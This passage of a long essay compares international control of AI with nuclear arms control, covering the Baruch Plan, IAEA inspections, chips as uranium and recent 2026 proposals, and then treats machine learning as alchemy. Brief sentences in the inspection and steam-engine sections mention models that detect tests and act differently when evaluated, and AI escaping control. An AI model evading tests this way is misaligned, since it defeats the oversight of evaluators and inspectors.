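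One problem was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, because the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. He objected that the Americans were asking to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game.

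Inspection created a similar difficulty, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme. The loss of sovereignty would therefore have been substantial in 1946, although *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, describes the sovereignty that states give up in arms control as largely symbolic.

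Neither the Soviet nor the American government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials thought the United States needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep the monopoly for years. By mid-1946 the US administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

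It is perhaps more surprising that a government with a monopoly on the atomic bomb offered to give it up at all. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to several circumstances. People had just lived through a terrible war and expected the next one to destroy whole cities. The United States was already helping to set up new international institutions, including the UN, and the atomic scientists had both prestige and organisations to campaign for control. Proposals that would have looked naive in 1938 became official policy for a few months.

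The problems of order and inspection apply to AI too. An American government that believed its companies were ahead would want to see inside Chinese laboratories before slowing its own, and Chinese officials would object for the same reasons Wallace did. But some differences make agreement on AI harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack. They see no such point for AI, so a state might always hope to gain by going further.

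### What governments built instead

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. His Atoms for Peace programme led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency did not own the world's uranium, and by then it could hardly have done so. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that prospectors had found far more of it than the planners of 1946 expected.

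The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they may use civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

By June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. These agreements set out what its inspectors may check, and their terms vary. The five nuclear-weapon states volunteer facilities for inspection, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about the ones it selects. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that their agreements cover only particular items. After Israel and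 the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but that November the head of the IAEA (2025) was still asking for full access.

The system has nevertheless worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances are part of the reason, because countries under American protection had less need for their own bombs. Atoms for Peace also contributed to proliferation, since India used technology it had received for peaceful purposes to make its first nuclear explosive.

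### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

In her 2025 review, cited earlier for its findings on arms races, Sophia Hatz examines how useful this history is for governing AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, then followed up their reference lists. She included 43 works, after excluding those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendation, or only proposed extending existing law to particular military uses.

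She sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within countries. Works in the last area are more about nuclear power stations than bombs, covering topics such as who should pay after an accident and which failures operators must report.

Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe rivalry over AI. It can also show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Finally, it makes bold options respectable. An American government once proposed handing its most powerful weapon to an international body, so people can at least discuss doing something similar with AI.

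This is a fair defence of studying the history, but the selection of works favours it. An author who concluded that nuclear history had nothing to teach about AI, and so recommended nothing, would not have been among the 43. The review also shows how scholars use the comparison, but not whether their proposals would work. Bold proposals can also be bad ones. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening Moscow with American atomic strikes on Soviet atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project belongs to the same tradition.

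### Are chips the new uranium?

Many of the works Hatz reviewed treat advanced computer chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. Nobody can inspect all the world's software, but developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run frontier models. The fullest statement of the idea is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. They also say that the comparison with uranium has limits.

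The comparison is strongest on supply. In the 1940s the Allies knew of only a few sources of rich uranium ore, chiefly the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which they removed from maps. The supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and the most advanced factories rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

Such a hold may not last, as General Groves learned when the Soviet Union found enough uranium of its own. A chip factory is much harder to build than a mine, but China has a strong incentive to try, and export controls increase it.

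Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find specks of enriched uranium on the cloth, sometimes long after the material has gone, but chips leave no such trace. A large data centre is easier to find than individual chips because of its size and its demand for electricity and cooling.

Uranium had no substitute, and the consultants of 1946 did not expect scientists to find one. But a developer short of the best chips can use more chips of lower quality, or methods that need less computing. On the earlier figures for the cost of a training run, 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips three months, or 8,000 chips a year. If better methods cut the computing tenfold, 800 chips could do the same job in a year, using about as much electricity as a large office building.

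The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody can set a comparable fixed number of chips for AI, because algorithms keep improving. Any limit on computing would have to fall as they improved, and officials would need to know about improvements that companies keep secret.

The most serious difference is that people can copy a trained model. Stealing a kilogram of plutonium yields only that kilogram and leaves the owner without it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can make any number of copies, and the owner may not notice. When a company publishes its weights, as several Chinese companies do, nobody can recall them. The 1946 plan could allow openness about science because knowledge was useless without uranium, but weights are already the finished product.

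Control over chips would still help after a model leaked, because serving millions of users or running thousands of copies takes many chips. It would do much less to stop someone from running a few copies to plan a cyberattack. Chips are therefore a reasonable counterpart to uranium for slowing the largest projects, at least while the chip supply stays concentrated, but a poor one for keeping existing models from reaching dangerous people.

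### What inspectors could check

An "IAEA for AI" would need specific tasks for its inspectors. The Department of Energy (2021) lists the technical measures the IAEA uses, and most of those for physical objects have a plausible counterpart in AI.

| What nuclear inspectors do | What AI inspectors might do | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Check accounts of nuclear material | Check registers of chips, from factory to data centre | Well for new chips, badly for those already sold |
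| Compare a plant with its declared design | Count the chips and see how they are connected | Well |
| Use seals and cameras to guard stores and equipment | Seal idle chips and watch who has access | Well |
| Measure the material | Measure electricity use and network traffic | Partly: this shows activity but not its purpose |
| Sample surfaces for telltale particles | Nothing equivalent | Not at all |

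The work would be large but not impossible. In 2014, IAEA inspectors spent about 13,000 days in the field, applied more than 23,000 seals and analysed more than 400 satellite images (IAEA, 2015). The agency's regular budget for safeguards was €131 million, a tiny fraction of what companies now spend on data centres.

The hardest task is telling whether chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers, which is also a problem for deterrence by sabotage. A developer could keep detailed records of each training run and let inspectors repeat random parts of it to check the results. That might catch a false account of a declared run, but it would not reveal an undeclared one elsewhere. It would also expose trade secrets, and perhaps customers' data, to people from rival countries. The consultants of 1946 had a similar fear about industrial secrets.

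Inspectors could also test finished models for dangerous abilities, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. But some models detect tests, and a company could show inspectors one model while using another.

Mauricio Baker is more optimistic in a 2023 study that Hatz reviewed. He concludes that governments could reduce these difficulties to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons if they focus on chips and develop the technical methods in advance. That is plausible for very large projects, but the smallest projects worth inspecting will become harder to find as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

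### A technology for everything

Critics of the comparison most often cite Maas's point that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. This alone does not invalidate the analogy, because atomic energy also had peaceful uses, and the consultants built their plan around the overlap between civilian and military work. But in 1946 nobody had yet built a commercial nuclear power station, and governments could have handed over the whole industry without closing a hospital or a bank. AI is already part of the economy, so strict control would cost the economy far more, and many more people would have reason to evade it.

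The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society much as electricity and the internet did, over decades, as people and organisations learn to use it. They oppose policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which try to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights. They argue that knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling, so such policies would need enforcement on a scale no government has managed.

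Narayanan and Kapoor also think non-proliferation could make society more fragile. A few companies would become single points of failure, and people who believed that dangerous models were out of reach would have less reason to prepare for them. They prefer resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering quickly. A request to a model for a persuasive email does not show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so they would put more effort into email filters and secure computers, where defenders can see an attack.

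Events in 2026 support part of this argument. The best published models lag the leading closed ones by only months, so keeping abilities scarce would gain little time unless the policy also stopped publication. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found are a good case for resilience, because people can switch to other encryption. But resilience also takes time, and defenders may not get the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Britain saw more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

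People who expect superintelligence soon reply instead that they do not want to control AI in general. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a signatory of an open letter for an international ban, proposes forbidding only the pursuit of superintelligence and leaving specialised tools alone. Email filters and backup systems protect a society that survives the first failure and learns from it, but there might be no chance to learn if a superintelligent system escaped control.

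This reply works if superintelligence is possible soon and governments can recognise an attempt to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control in this way, so the two sides disagree more about the technology than about treaties. But even people convinced of the danger need a boundary that inspectors can find. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That was true for the atom, but nuclear inspectors had a material to target, whereas an AI company could approach superintelligence by improving the same model it sells to accountants.

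### From OpenAI's proposal to the Manchester Compact

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Under their proposal, projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. They suggested tracking computing and energy use, and wanted the agency to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. States accepted the IAEA's inspectors partly because they got reactors and expertise in return, but the three said little about what countries without frontier companies would receive.

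O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, tries to fill this gap. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. This arrangement is much closer to the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is open to the same complaint, that a club of rich states would keep the best technology for itself.

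Others want a "CERN for AI". CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European governments have pooled money for particle physics since 1954. It publishes its results and does no military work. An AI laboratory on this model could give researchers outside the big companies enough computing power to study safety. It would not control AI development elsewhere, because the model has no provision for that: CERN has never had to stop a country from building its own accelerator. If governments also banned frontier research everywhere else, the laboratory would resemble the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 and face the same difficulties.

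Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used nuclear law as a model for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a court could dissolve an offending company. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would require the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

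The bill's definition of superintelligence may cause problems. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that covers AI exceeding human abilities "across most domains" or able to disempower humanity. MeriTalk describes a summary that also covers systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. If OpenAI was right to announce the era of AGI that month, a ban with the broader wording might apply to products already on sale. Violations would probably also be harder to prove than in a nuclear case, where a laboratory can identify plutonium, because a prosecutor would have to show that a program was more intelligent than a person.

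The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before Sanders and Casar presented it, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, chose a softer approach on 30 November. He wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the next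 G20 meeting, in Miami. The Manchester summit will be on 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham's proposal avoids many of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan. It does not ask anyone to hand over an industry, and Downing Street announced no punishments. It also includes independent checks, so governments would not have to rely only on each other's word. But it does not yet specify who would choose the experts or what would happen if a developer refused them entry. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that in September Trump called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and a text vague enough for both to sign may not require either to admit inspectors.

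### Does agreement need a Hiroshima?

Several scholars in Hatz's review doubt that governments will agree on AI without the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima. The diplomats of 1946 already knew what an atomic bomb could do. But the worst predictions about AI still depend on theory, and people who have seen the same evidence disagree about them.

Hiroshima made international control a serious subject but did not produce an agreement. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had each put forward a plan that it knew the other would refuse. The IAEA was founded twelve years after the bombing, in large part because of the promise of cheap power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 23 years. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that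 a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers see a similar common interest.

An AI disaster might also be much harder to interpret. When a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in November 2026, Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, judging by the attack's speed and nature, but investigators had not identified them. After a worse incident, each government could blame a rival, a criminal gang or one careless company. Fear could then lead to threats like Eliot's ultimatum as easily as to a treaty.

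The lesson of 1946 may be more about timing. Oppenheimer and the other consultants began more than five months after Hiroshima, and by the time they finished in March, the discovery of Soviet spies and a crisis over Iran had soured relations with Moscow. An earlier start would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. But if an AI disaster makes governments willing to negotiate, they may not stay willing for long. They will get further if engineers have already worked out how to count chips and check a training run.

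## Machine learning as alchemy

The designers of the atomic bomb could calculate how it would work before building it, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Critics have called this approach to AI alchemy since 1965.

Over the past few decades, historians of science have abandoned most of the familiar story behind the insult, in which deluded or dishonest men tried to make gold until chemists discovered how matter behaves. Their newer account makes a better comparison with AI.

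### A grey wolf eats a king

Alchemy began in Greek-speaking Egypt in the first centuries CE, according to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science. Many later alchemists, in the Islamic world and in Europe, thought that every metal consisted of two ingredients, which they called mercury and sulphur, in different proportions. If so, a skilled worker could turn lead into gold by changing the proportions. The idea fitted what miners saw, because lead ore often contains silver. It was wrong because lead and gold are both elements, and no chemical process turns one element into another.

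Besides attempts to make gold, alchemy covered medicines and much of what people would now call chemical technology, such as refining ores, making pigments and distilling alcohol, as Newman (2015) explains in *The Problem of Alchemy*. Discover's *Isaac Newton, World's Most Famous Alchemist* credits alchemists with new alloys, acids and distillation apparatus. In 1669 Hennig Brand of Hamburg obtained phosphorus when he boiled down large quantities of urine in the hope of making the philosophers' stone, a substance that would turn other metals into gold.

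Alchemists often wrote in code. In one famous recipe, a grey wolf devours a king, the reader burns the wolf, and the king comes out alive. This is a working method for purifying gold. The king is gold and the wolf is stibnite, an ore made of antimony and sulphur. When impure gold melts with stibnite, the sulphur combines with the other metals and the gold sinks with the antimony. Strong heat then drives off the antimony and leaves purer gold.

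Alchemists wrote in code because a good process was worth money, many of them thought the knowledge too dangerous for ordinary people, and rulers worried about their coinage. In 1404 the English Parliament made it a crime to multiply gold or silver. But the code also made mistakes hard to find. A reader whose experiment failed could not tell whether the recipe was wrong, the ingredients were impure or he had misunderstood the code.

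### Boyle wanted the stone too

Robert Boyle is often the hero of the old story. In *The Sceptical Chymist* (1661) he attacked the belief that fire breaks everything down into a few basic ingredients. He described his experiments at length so that others could repeat them. He also took substances such as saltpetre apart and put them back together, which was good evidence that he had found their parts. Newman shows that Isaac Newton copied out Boyle's descriptions of this work and used Boyle's word "redintegration" for recombining the colours of the spectrum into white light.

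Boyle also searched for the philosophers' stone for much of his adult life. Newton copied out or composed about a million words on alchemy, and Leibniz and Locke studied it too. None of them thought they were leaving chemistry to do so. In *Alchemy vs. chemistry* (1998), William Newman and Lawrence Principe traced how writers used the two words and found no widely accepted distinction between them until the end of the seventeenth century, if then. Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman note that historians now commonly use the old spelling "chymistry" for the undivided field.

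The best chymists in Europe gave up trying to make gold in the 1720s, but Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, finds no proof from the time that it was impossible. The theoretical objections had hardly changed since the thirteenth century, and the newer idea that all matter consists of the same tiny particles made transmutation seem easier. Principe argues that the chymists stopped because chemistry needed to become respectable.

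His evidence comes from the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris. The minister who founded it in 1666 banned work on the stone, but its leading chymist at the time carried on in its laboratory. Wilhelm Homberg, its chief chemist from 1691 to 1715, claimed in print that he had turned some mercury into gold. This embarrassed the Académie's secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, who was not a chemist and thought little of chemistry. When Homberg died, Fontenelle wrote in his eulogy that Homberg had been too capable to seek the stone.

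In 1722 Homberg's former student Étienne-François Geoffroy gave a public lecture on the tricks of fraudulent gold-makers, such as crucibles with gold under a false bottom. Most of it came from a 1617 book meant to help honest alchemists spot cheats, and Geoffroy never claimed that all gold-making was fraud, though people have often treated the lecture as the end of alchemy. A banking scheme had just collapsed because France had too little gold to back its notes, and the Regent was rumoured to have ordered the Académie's chemists to make some. Principe suspects that the lecture was mainly public relations.

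Principe doesn't claim that chemists abandoned transmutation only to gain respectability, and his account covers mostly Paris. German authors kept publishing about gold-making into the 1760s. But The Economist's *Alchemists ancient and modern* (2011) reports that Principe found no paper from the period that even tried to refute transmutation. The chemists were right to abandon it, but their reasons had little to do with evidence.

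### Phlogiston and the balance

Chemists after 1720 still lacked a good account of burning. Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician, taught that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and gives it off as it burns. He thought metals contained it too, and that a metal lost its phlogiston when it rusted or turned to powder in a furnace, leaving a "calx". In his theory, charcoal was rich in phlogiston, so a smelter who heated a calx with charcoal put the phlogiston back and recovered the metal.

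Phlogiston does not exist, but the theory was useful. It connected burning, rusting and smelting, which really are related, and it helped chemists decide which experiments to try next. Joseph Priestley believed in it all his life. In 1774 he heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He called the gas "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it had no phlogiston of its own and so absorbed it readily.

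The difficulty was that a metal becomes heavier when it turns into a calx, which is odd if it has lost something. Antoine Lavoisier, a French chemist, sealed tin in a glass vessel and heated it. The vessel weighed the same afterwards, although some of the tin had turned to calx. When he broke the seal, air rushed in and the weight rose, which showed that the metal had taken something from the air.

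In his best-known experiment, Lavoisier heated mercury in a closed volume of air for 12 days and collected 45 grains (about 2.4 grams) of red calx. When he heated the calx more strongly, it yielded 41½ grains of mercury and seven or eight cubic inches of gas. That much gas weighs about 3½ grains, which accounts for the difference. It was the same gas Priestley had produced, and Lavoisier named it oxygen. Burning was combination with oxygen, so phlogiston was no longer needed to explain it.

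Alchemical names such as "grey wolf", used for antimony ore, gave no indication of what a substance contained. In 1787 Lavoisier and three colleagues replaced the old names of substances with names based on their composition. "Oil of vitriol" became sulphuric acid and "flowers of zinc" became zinc oxide. A chemist who had never seen zinc oxide could now tell from its name that it was made of zinc and oxygen.

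By 1800 chemists had several things that the alchemists had lacked:

- a rule that weight in equals weight out, which exposed many mistakes
- a working definition of an element, as anything that nobody had yet managed to break down
- names that described composition
- ways to collect, measure and compare gases
- journals in which strangers could check a result and object to it.

Chemists in Lavoisier's time still had no periodic table and no atomic theory that predicted the proportions in which elements combine. Lavoisier's list of 33 elements included light and heat. Chemistry became reliable well before it was complete, largely because chemists agreed on names for substances and on how to track their weights through a reaction.

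### Dreyfus and the chess player aged ten

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the first to make a full argument out of the comparison. His brother Stuart worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the American military, and according to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through him to assess its AI research. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) was the result.

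Dreyfus was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols such as words or chess moves. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus compared these predictions with the results. A chess program by Simon and two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. The American government had spent about $16 million on machine translation and mainly learned how hard it was. In most areas, Dreyfus found early success on easy tasks, followed by large claims and then very little further progress. The exception was pattern recognition, which had been difficult from the start.

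Dreyfus thought AI's early successes had misled people, just as alchemists' success at distilling mercury had encouraged centuries of attempts to turn lead into gold. To mock the argument that nobody had proved human-level AI impossible, he rewrote a passage by two AI researchers in the voice of a fifteenth-century alchemist who saw no reason to suppose that the philosophers' stone would never be found.

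Besides complaining about slow progress, Dreyfus argued that good chess players notice an undefended rook because a vague awareness of the whole board draws their attention to it, not because they search through thousands of moves. He said people also see what matters in a problem and tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it. Dreyfus thought that no digital computer could do these things, because it has to break every task into separate, definite steps. He recommended that people and computers work together for the time being, and that researchers look for an entirely different sort of machine in the long run.

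Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not extend to ordinary language or vision, but he was wrong about the limits of computers, and two years later he lost a game of chess to one. He saw stagnation in four areas: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski (2024) judged in *Alchemy and AI* that neural networks had overtaken people in all of them except problem solving. That exception looks out of date now that AI systems can solve research-level problems in mathematics. Simon's predictions also came true, decades later than he expected.

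Dreyfus pointed out that people eventually made gold from lead, once they worked on the nucleus of the atom instead of its chemistry. AI advanced in a similar way when researchers stopped writing rules and started training networks on examples. But Dreyfus had advised researchers to understand the problem before spending more on it, and those who succeeded mostly spent more before they understood it. His mistake is a reason to be careful about using the word "alchemy" to predict what AI cannot do.

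### Rahimi's lecture

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, brought the word "alchemy" back in December 2017, when the systems he criticised were working very well. He and Benjamin Recht had won a prize at the main machine-learning conference for a ten-year-old paper. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises his acceptance speech as saying that the field had come to depend on more and more tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood.

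In one of his examples, he ran gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, on a network so simple that mathematicians could write down the right answer. The error dropped quickly, then almost stopped falling well short of that answer, though another standard method reached it. If that can happen with a network this simple, someone whose large network fails to learn has little chance of working out why.

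He and Recht also relayed an engineer's report that a system had stopped working over a weekend. Somebody on another team had changed how the underlying software rounded numbers. The error rate rose from under 25 per cent to about 99.97 per cent.

François Chollet, another Google researcher, agreed that people in the field relied on "folklore and magic spells", according to an article quoted in *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (Bownds, 2018). In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi had not meant "alchemy" as an insult. They meant a method that produces practical results before people understand it, which is close to how historians now describe the real alchemists.

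Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, took the comparison to alchemy as an insult and said it was also wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone could explain them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He compared attacking engineers for this to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who explained it.

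LeCun also thought the attitude was dangerous. He wrote that machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed. Researchers preferred methods with good theorems. Fontenelle, who had wanted chemistry to look more like geometry, also pushed out work that embarrassed his discipline, but what he rejected happened to be something that did not work. Respectability seems a poor way to choose between methods, since it led machine-learning researchers to reject one that did work.

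Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* removed much of the disagreement between them. He agreed that alchemical methods were important and that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let newcomers learn what experts like LeCun knew by instinct. He wrote that people at the time talked only about whole models and never about small building blocks, which made the work look like magic.

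This is a much more modest demand than a complete theory, and the history of chemistry supports it. Lavoisier's sealed-vessel experiment was simple enough for anyone with a good balance to repeat, and its result applied to every fire.

### Taking the parts out one at a time

Rahimi and several colleagues made the demand more specific in 2018. They wanted researchers to delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and check whether it still worked, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. They also wanted basic sanity tests run on the results.

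One experiment they cited shows why this was necessary. Several teams had published new designs for language models and reported that each was better than a standard design from 1997. Gábor Melis and two colleagues suspected that the teams had tuned their own designs more carefully. Every network has settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment that gradient descent makes. Melis's group used a computer to search for the best settings for the old design and two newer ones, with the same effort for each, and the old design performed best.

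The published improvements in scores were real, but the researchers had given the wrong reason for them, and others were building on that explanation. In another case, researchers removed most of the complicated components from a leading translation system, and it translated better. An alchemist who made a good dye from nine ingredients had the same trouble knowing which of them mattered.

These checks take little work compared with developing a theory, and researchers now use them widely. They are harder to apply to the largest models. A company cannot train a frontier model twenty times with a different part missing each time, so it has to experiment on small models and hope the results hold at full size.

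### Who paid for the steam engine

People often use LeCun's best example, the steam engine, to justify waiting. Thomas Newcomen's first successful engine pumped water from an English mine in 1712, more than a century before Carnot published his theory in 1824. Physicists completed the basic laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

Some of the relevant science did come before the steam engine, though. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder and cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Natural philosophers had worked out only in the 1640s that air has weight. In the 1760s, Watt measured how much heat steam carries and discussed the puzzling result with the chemist Joseph Black, who had already discovered the reason for it. Watt's great improvement was to condense the steam in a separate chamber, so that the engine did not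 have to reheat its cylinder at every stroke. Newcomen and Watt each had a few reliable facts of the kind Rahimi was asking for, though neither had a theory of engines.

Carnot then showed what engineers had been missing. In the form that later physicists gave to his result, the largest possible share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*cold / *T*hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 150°C (423 K) and condenses it at 40°C (313 K) can convert at most 26 per cent. Watt's engines managed a few per cent, so there was plenty of room for improvement, and hotter steam was the way to raise the limit. Carnot got this right while believing that heat was a fluid, the same one that Lavoisier had put on his list of elements.

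By one official count, about 230 boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Some engineers blamed mysterious gases that formed inside the boiler. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, partly with federal money, burst boilers on purpose to find the cause. Its committee showed that a slow rise in ordinary steam pressure could cause a violent explosion. Congress passed a weak law in 1838. In 1852 it passed a much stronger one, which required inspectors to test boilers under pressure and set a limit for each, and deaths from explosions fell.

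LeCun is therefore right about the order of events. His example is also somewhat encouraging, because engineers made boilers much safer with tests, limits and inspectors, without help from Carnot's theory. But this happened 140 years after Newcomen's engine, and passengers bore most of the risk in the meantime.

The solution was possible because boiler explosions were obvious, they killed only people nearby, so others could learn from them, and nearly all the danger depended on pressure, which a gauge could measure. A frontier model, by contrast, may fail unnoticed, as when it gives convincing wrong answers. Some of the feared failures would not be confined to one place, and no one has found a measurable quantity that accounts for most of the danger, as pressure did for boilers.

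Cryptography is a less comforting precedent than steam power. A cryptography teacher writing on the blog Windows on Theory tells students that the field was once like alchemy. Before the mathematics of the twentieth century, people trusted a cipher if they and their friends couldn't break it. That was weak evidence, because an enemy could be cleverer. Unlike boiler inspections, tests of AI models face adversaries. People trying to misuse a model look for weaknesses in the tests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might do the same.

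### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026, fourteen researchers published *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). They admit that training large models "remains more alchemy than science", but they argue that pieces of a scientific theory of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) already exist. They propose to call this theory learning mechanics.

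Ordinary mechanics describes how forces move objects through space. In training, the data and the learning rule similarly move a network, step by step, through the space of its possible parameters. Unlike alchemists, researchers know the exact equation for every step and can record every parameter at every moment. Training is hard to understand because an enormous number of parts act on one another.

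They collect five kinds of evidence. The first is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks completely. Take a network of two layers that only multiplies and adds. The patterns in its data have different strengths. If *s* is the strength of a pattern and *a* is how much of it the network has learned so far, the speed of learning is proportional to

*a* × (*s* − *a*)

Learning starts slowly because *a* is almost zero, then speeds up, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so a pattern a hundred times weaker takes about a hundred times longer to learn. Rahimi's 2017 toy network was of this type, and the formula largely explains why it seemed to get stuck. It had learned the strong patterns and had barely started on the weak ones.

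Other networks become simpler to analyze when theorists treat them as infinitely wide, much as a gas is easier to describe as a whole than molecule by molecule. This second line of work showed that a very wide network can learn in two different ways, depending on how large its outputs are at the start. It may barely change how it represents the data internally and adjust only the final answer, or it may develop new internal features, as practical networks need to do.

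The third kind of evidence is simple laws that researchers discovered by measurement. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the error. In a valley of curvature *c*, a step with learning rate *η* multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηc*. If *c* is greater than 2/*η*, each step should overshoot by more than the last until the network leaves the valley. In real networks, the curvature rises until it reaches about 2/*η* and then stays there. Overshooting pushes the network towards flatter ground, and theorists can now use this to explain much of why the curvature stops rising. They can't yet explain in general why it rises in the first place.

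The most practical success concerns the settings that Melis had to search for. Theorists worked out how the learning rate and a few other settings should change as a network gets wider, which replaced some of Chollet's magic spells with arithmetic. A company can therefore tune a small, cheap model and use nearly the same settings for a large one.

Finally, networks of different designs often end up alike. Given the same random noise, image generators built in quite different ways produced almost identical pictures. If the details of the design matter little, a theory may be able to ignore them. Simon and colleagues add that the amount of agreement depends on how researchers measure it.

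This collection is respectable, but it was chosen to support an argument. Most of the exact results concern networks far simpler than a frontier model, and the paper concedes that theory is little used in everyday practice. Theorists cannot explain why the best training algorithms beat simpler ones. They also have no agreed mathematical definition of a "feature", the thing that interpretability researchers look for inside a model. Their measuring tools are excellent, but they lack an equivalent of the list of elements that chemists had by 1800.

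Simon and colleagues answer the objection that people have tried for decades to find a theory by pointing out that the large networks it must explain are recent. They answer the objection that AI will soon work out the theory itself by arguing that people who want to supervise AI will need a theory they can read. That seems right whoever discovers the theory.

### Predicting the loss but not the abilities

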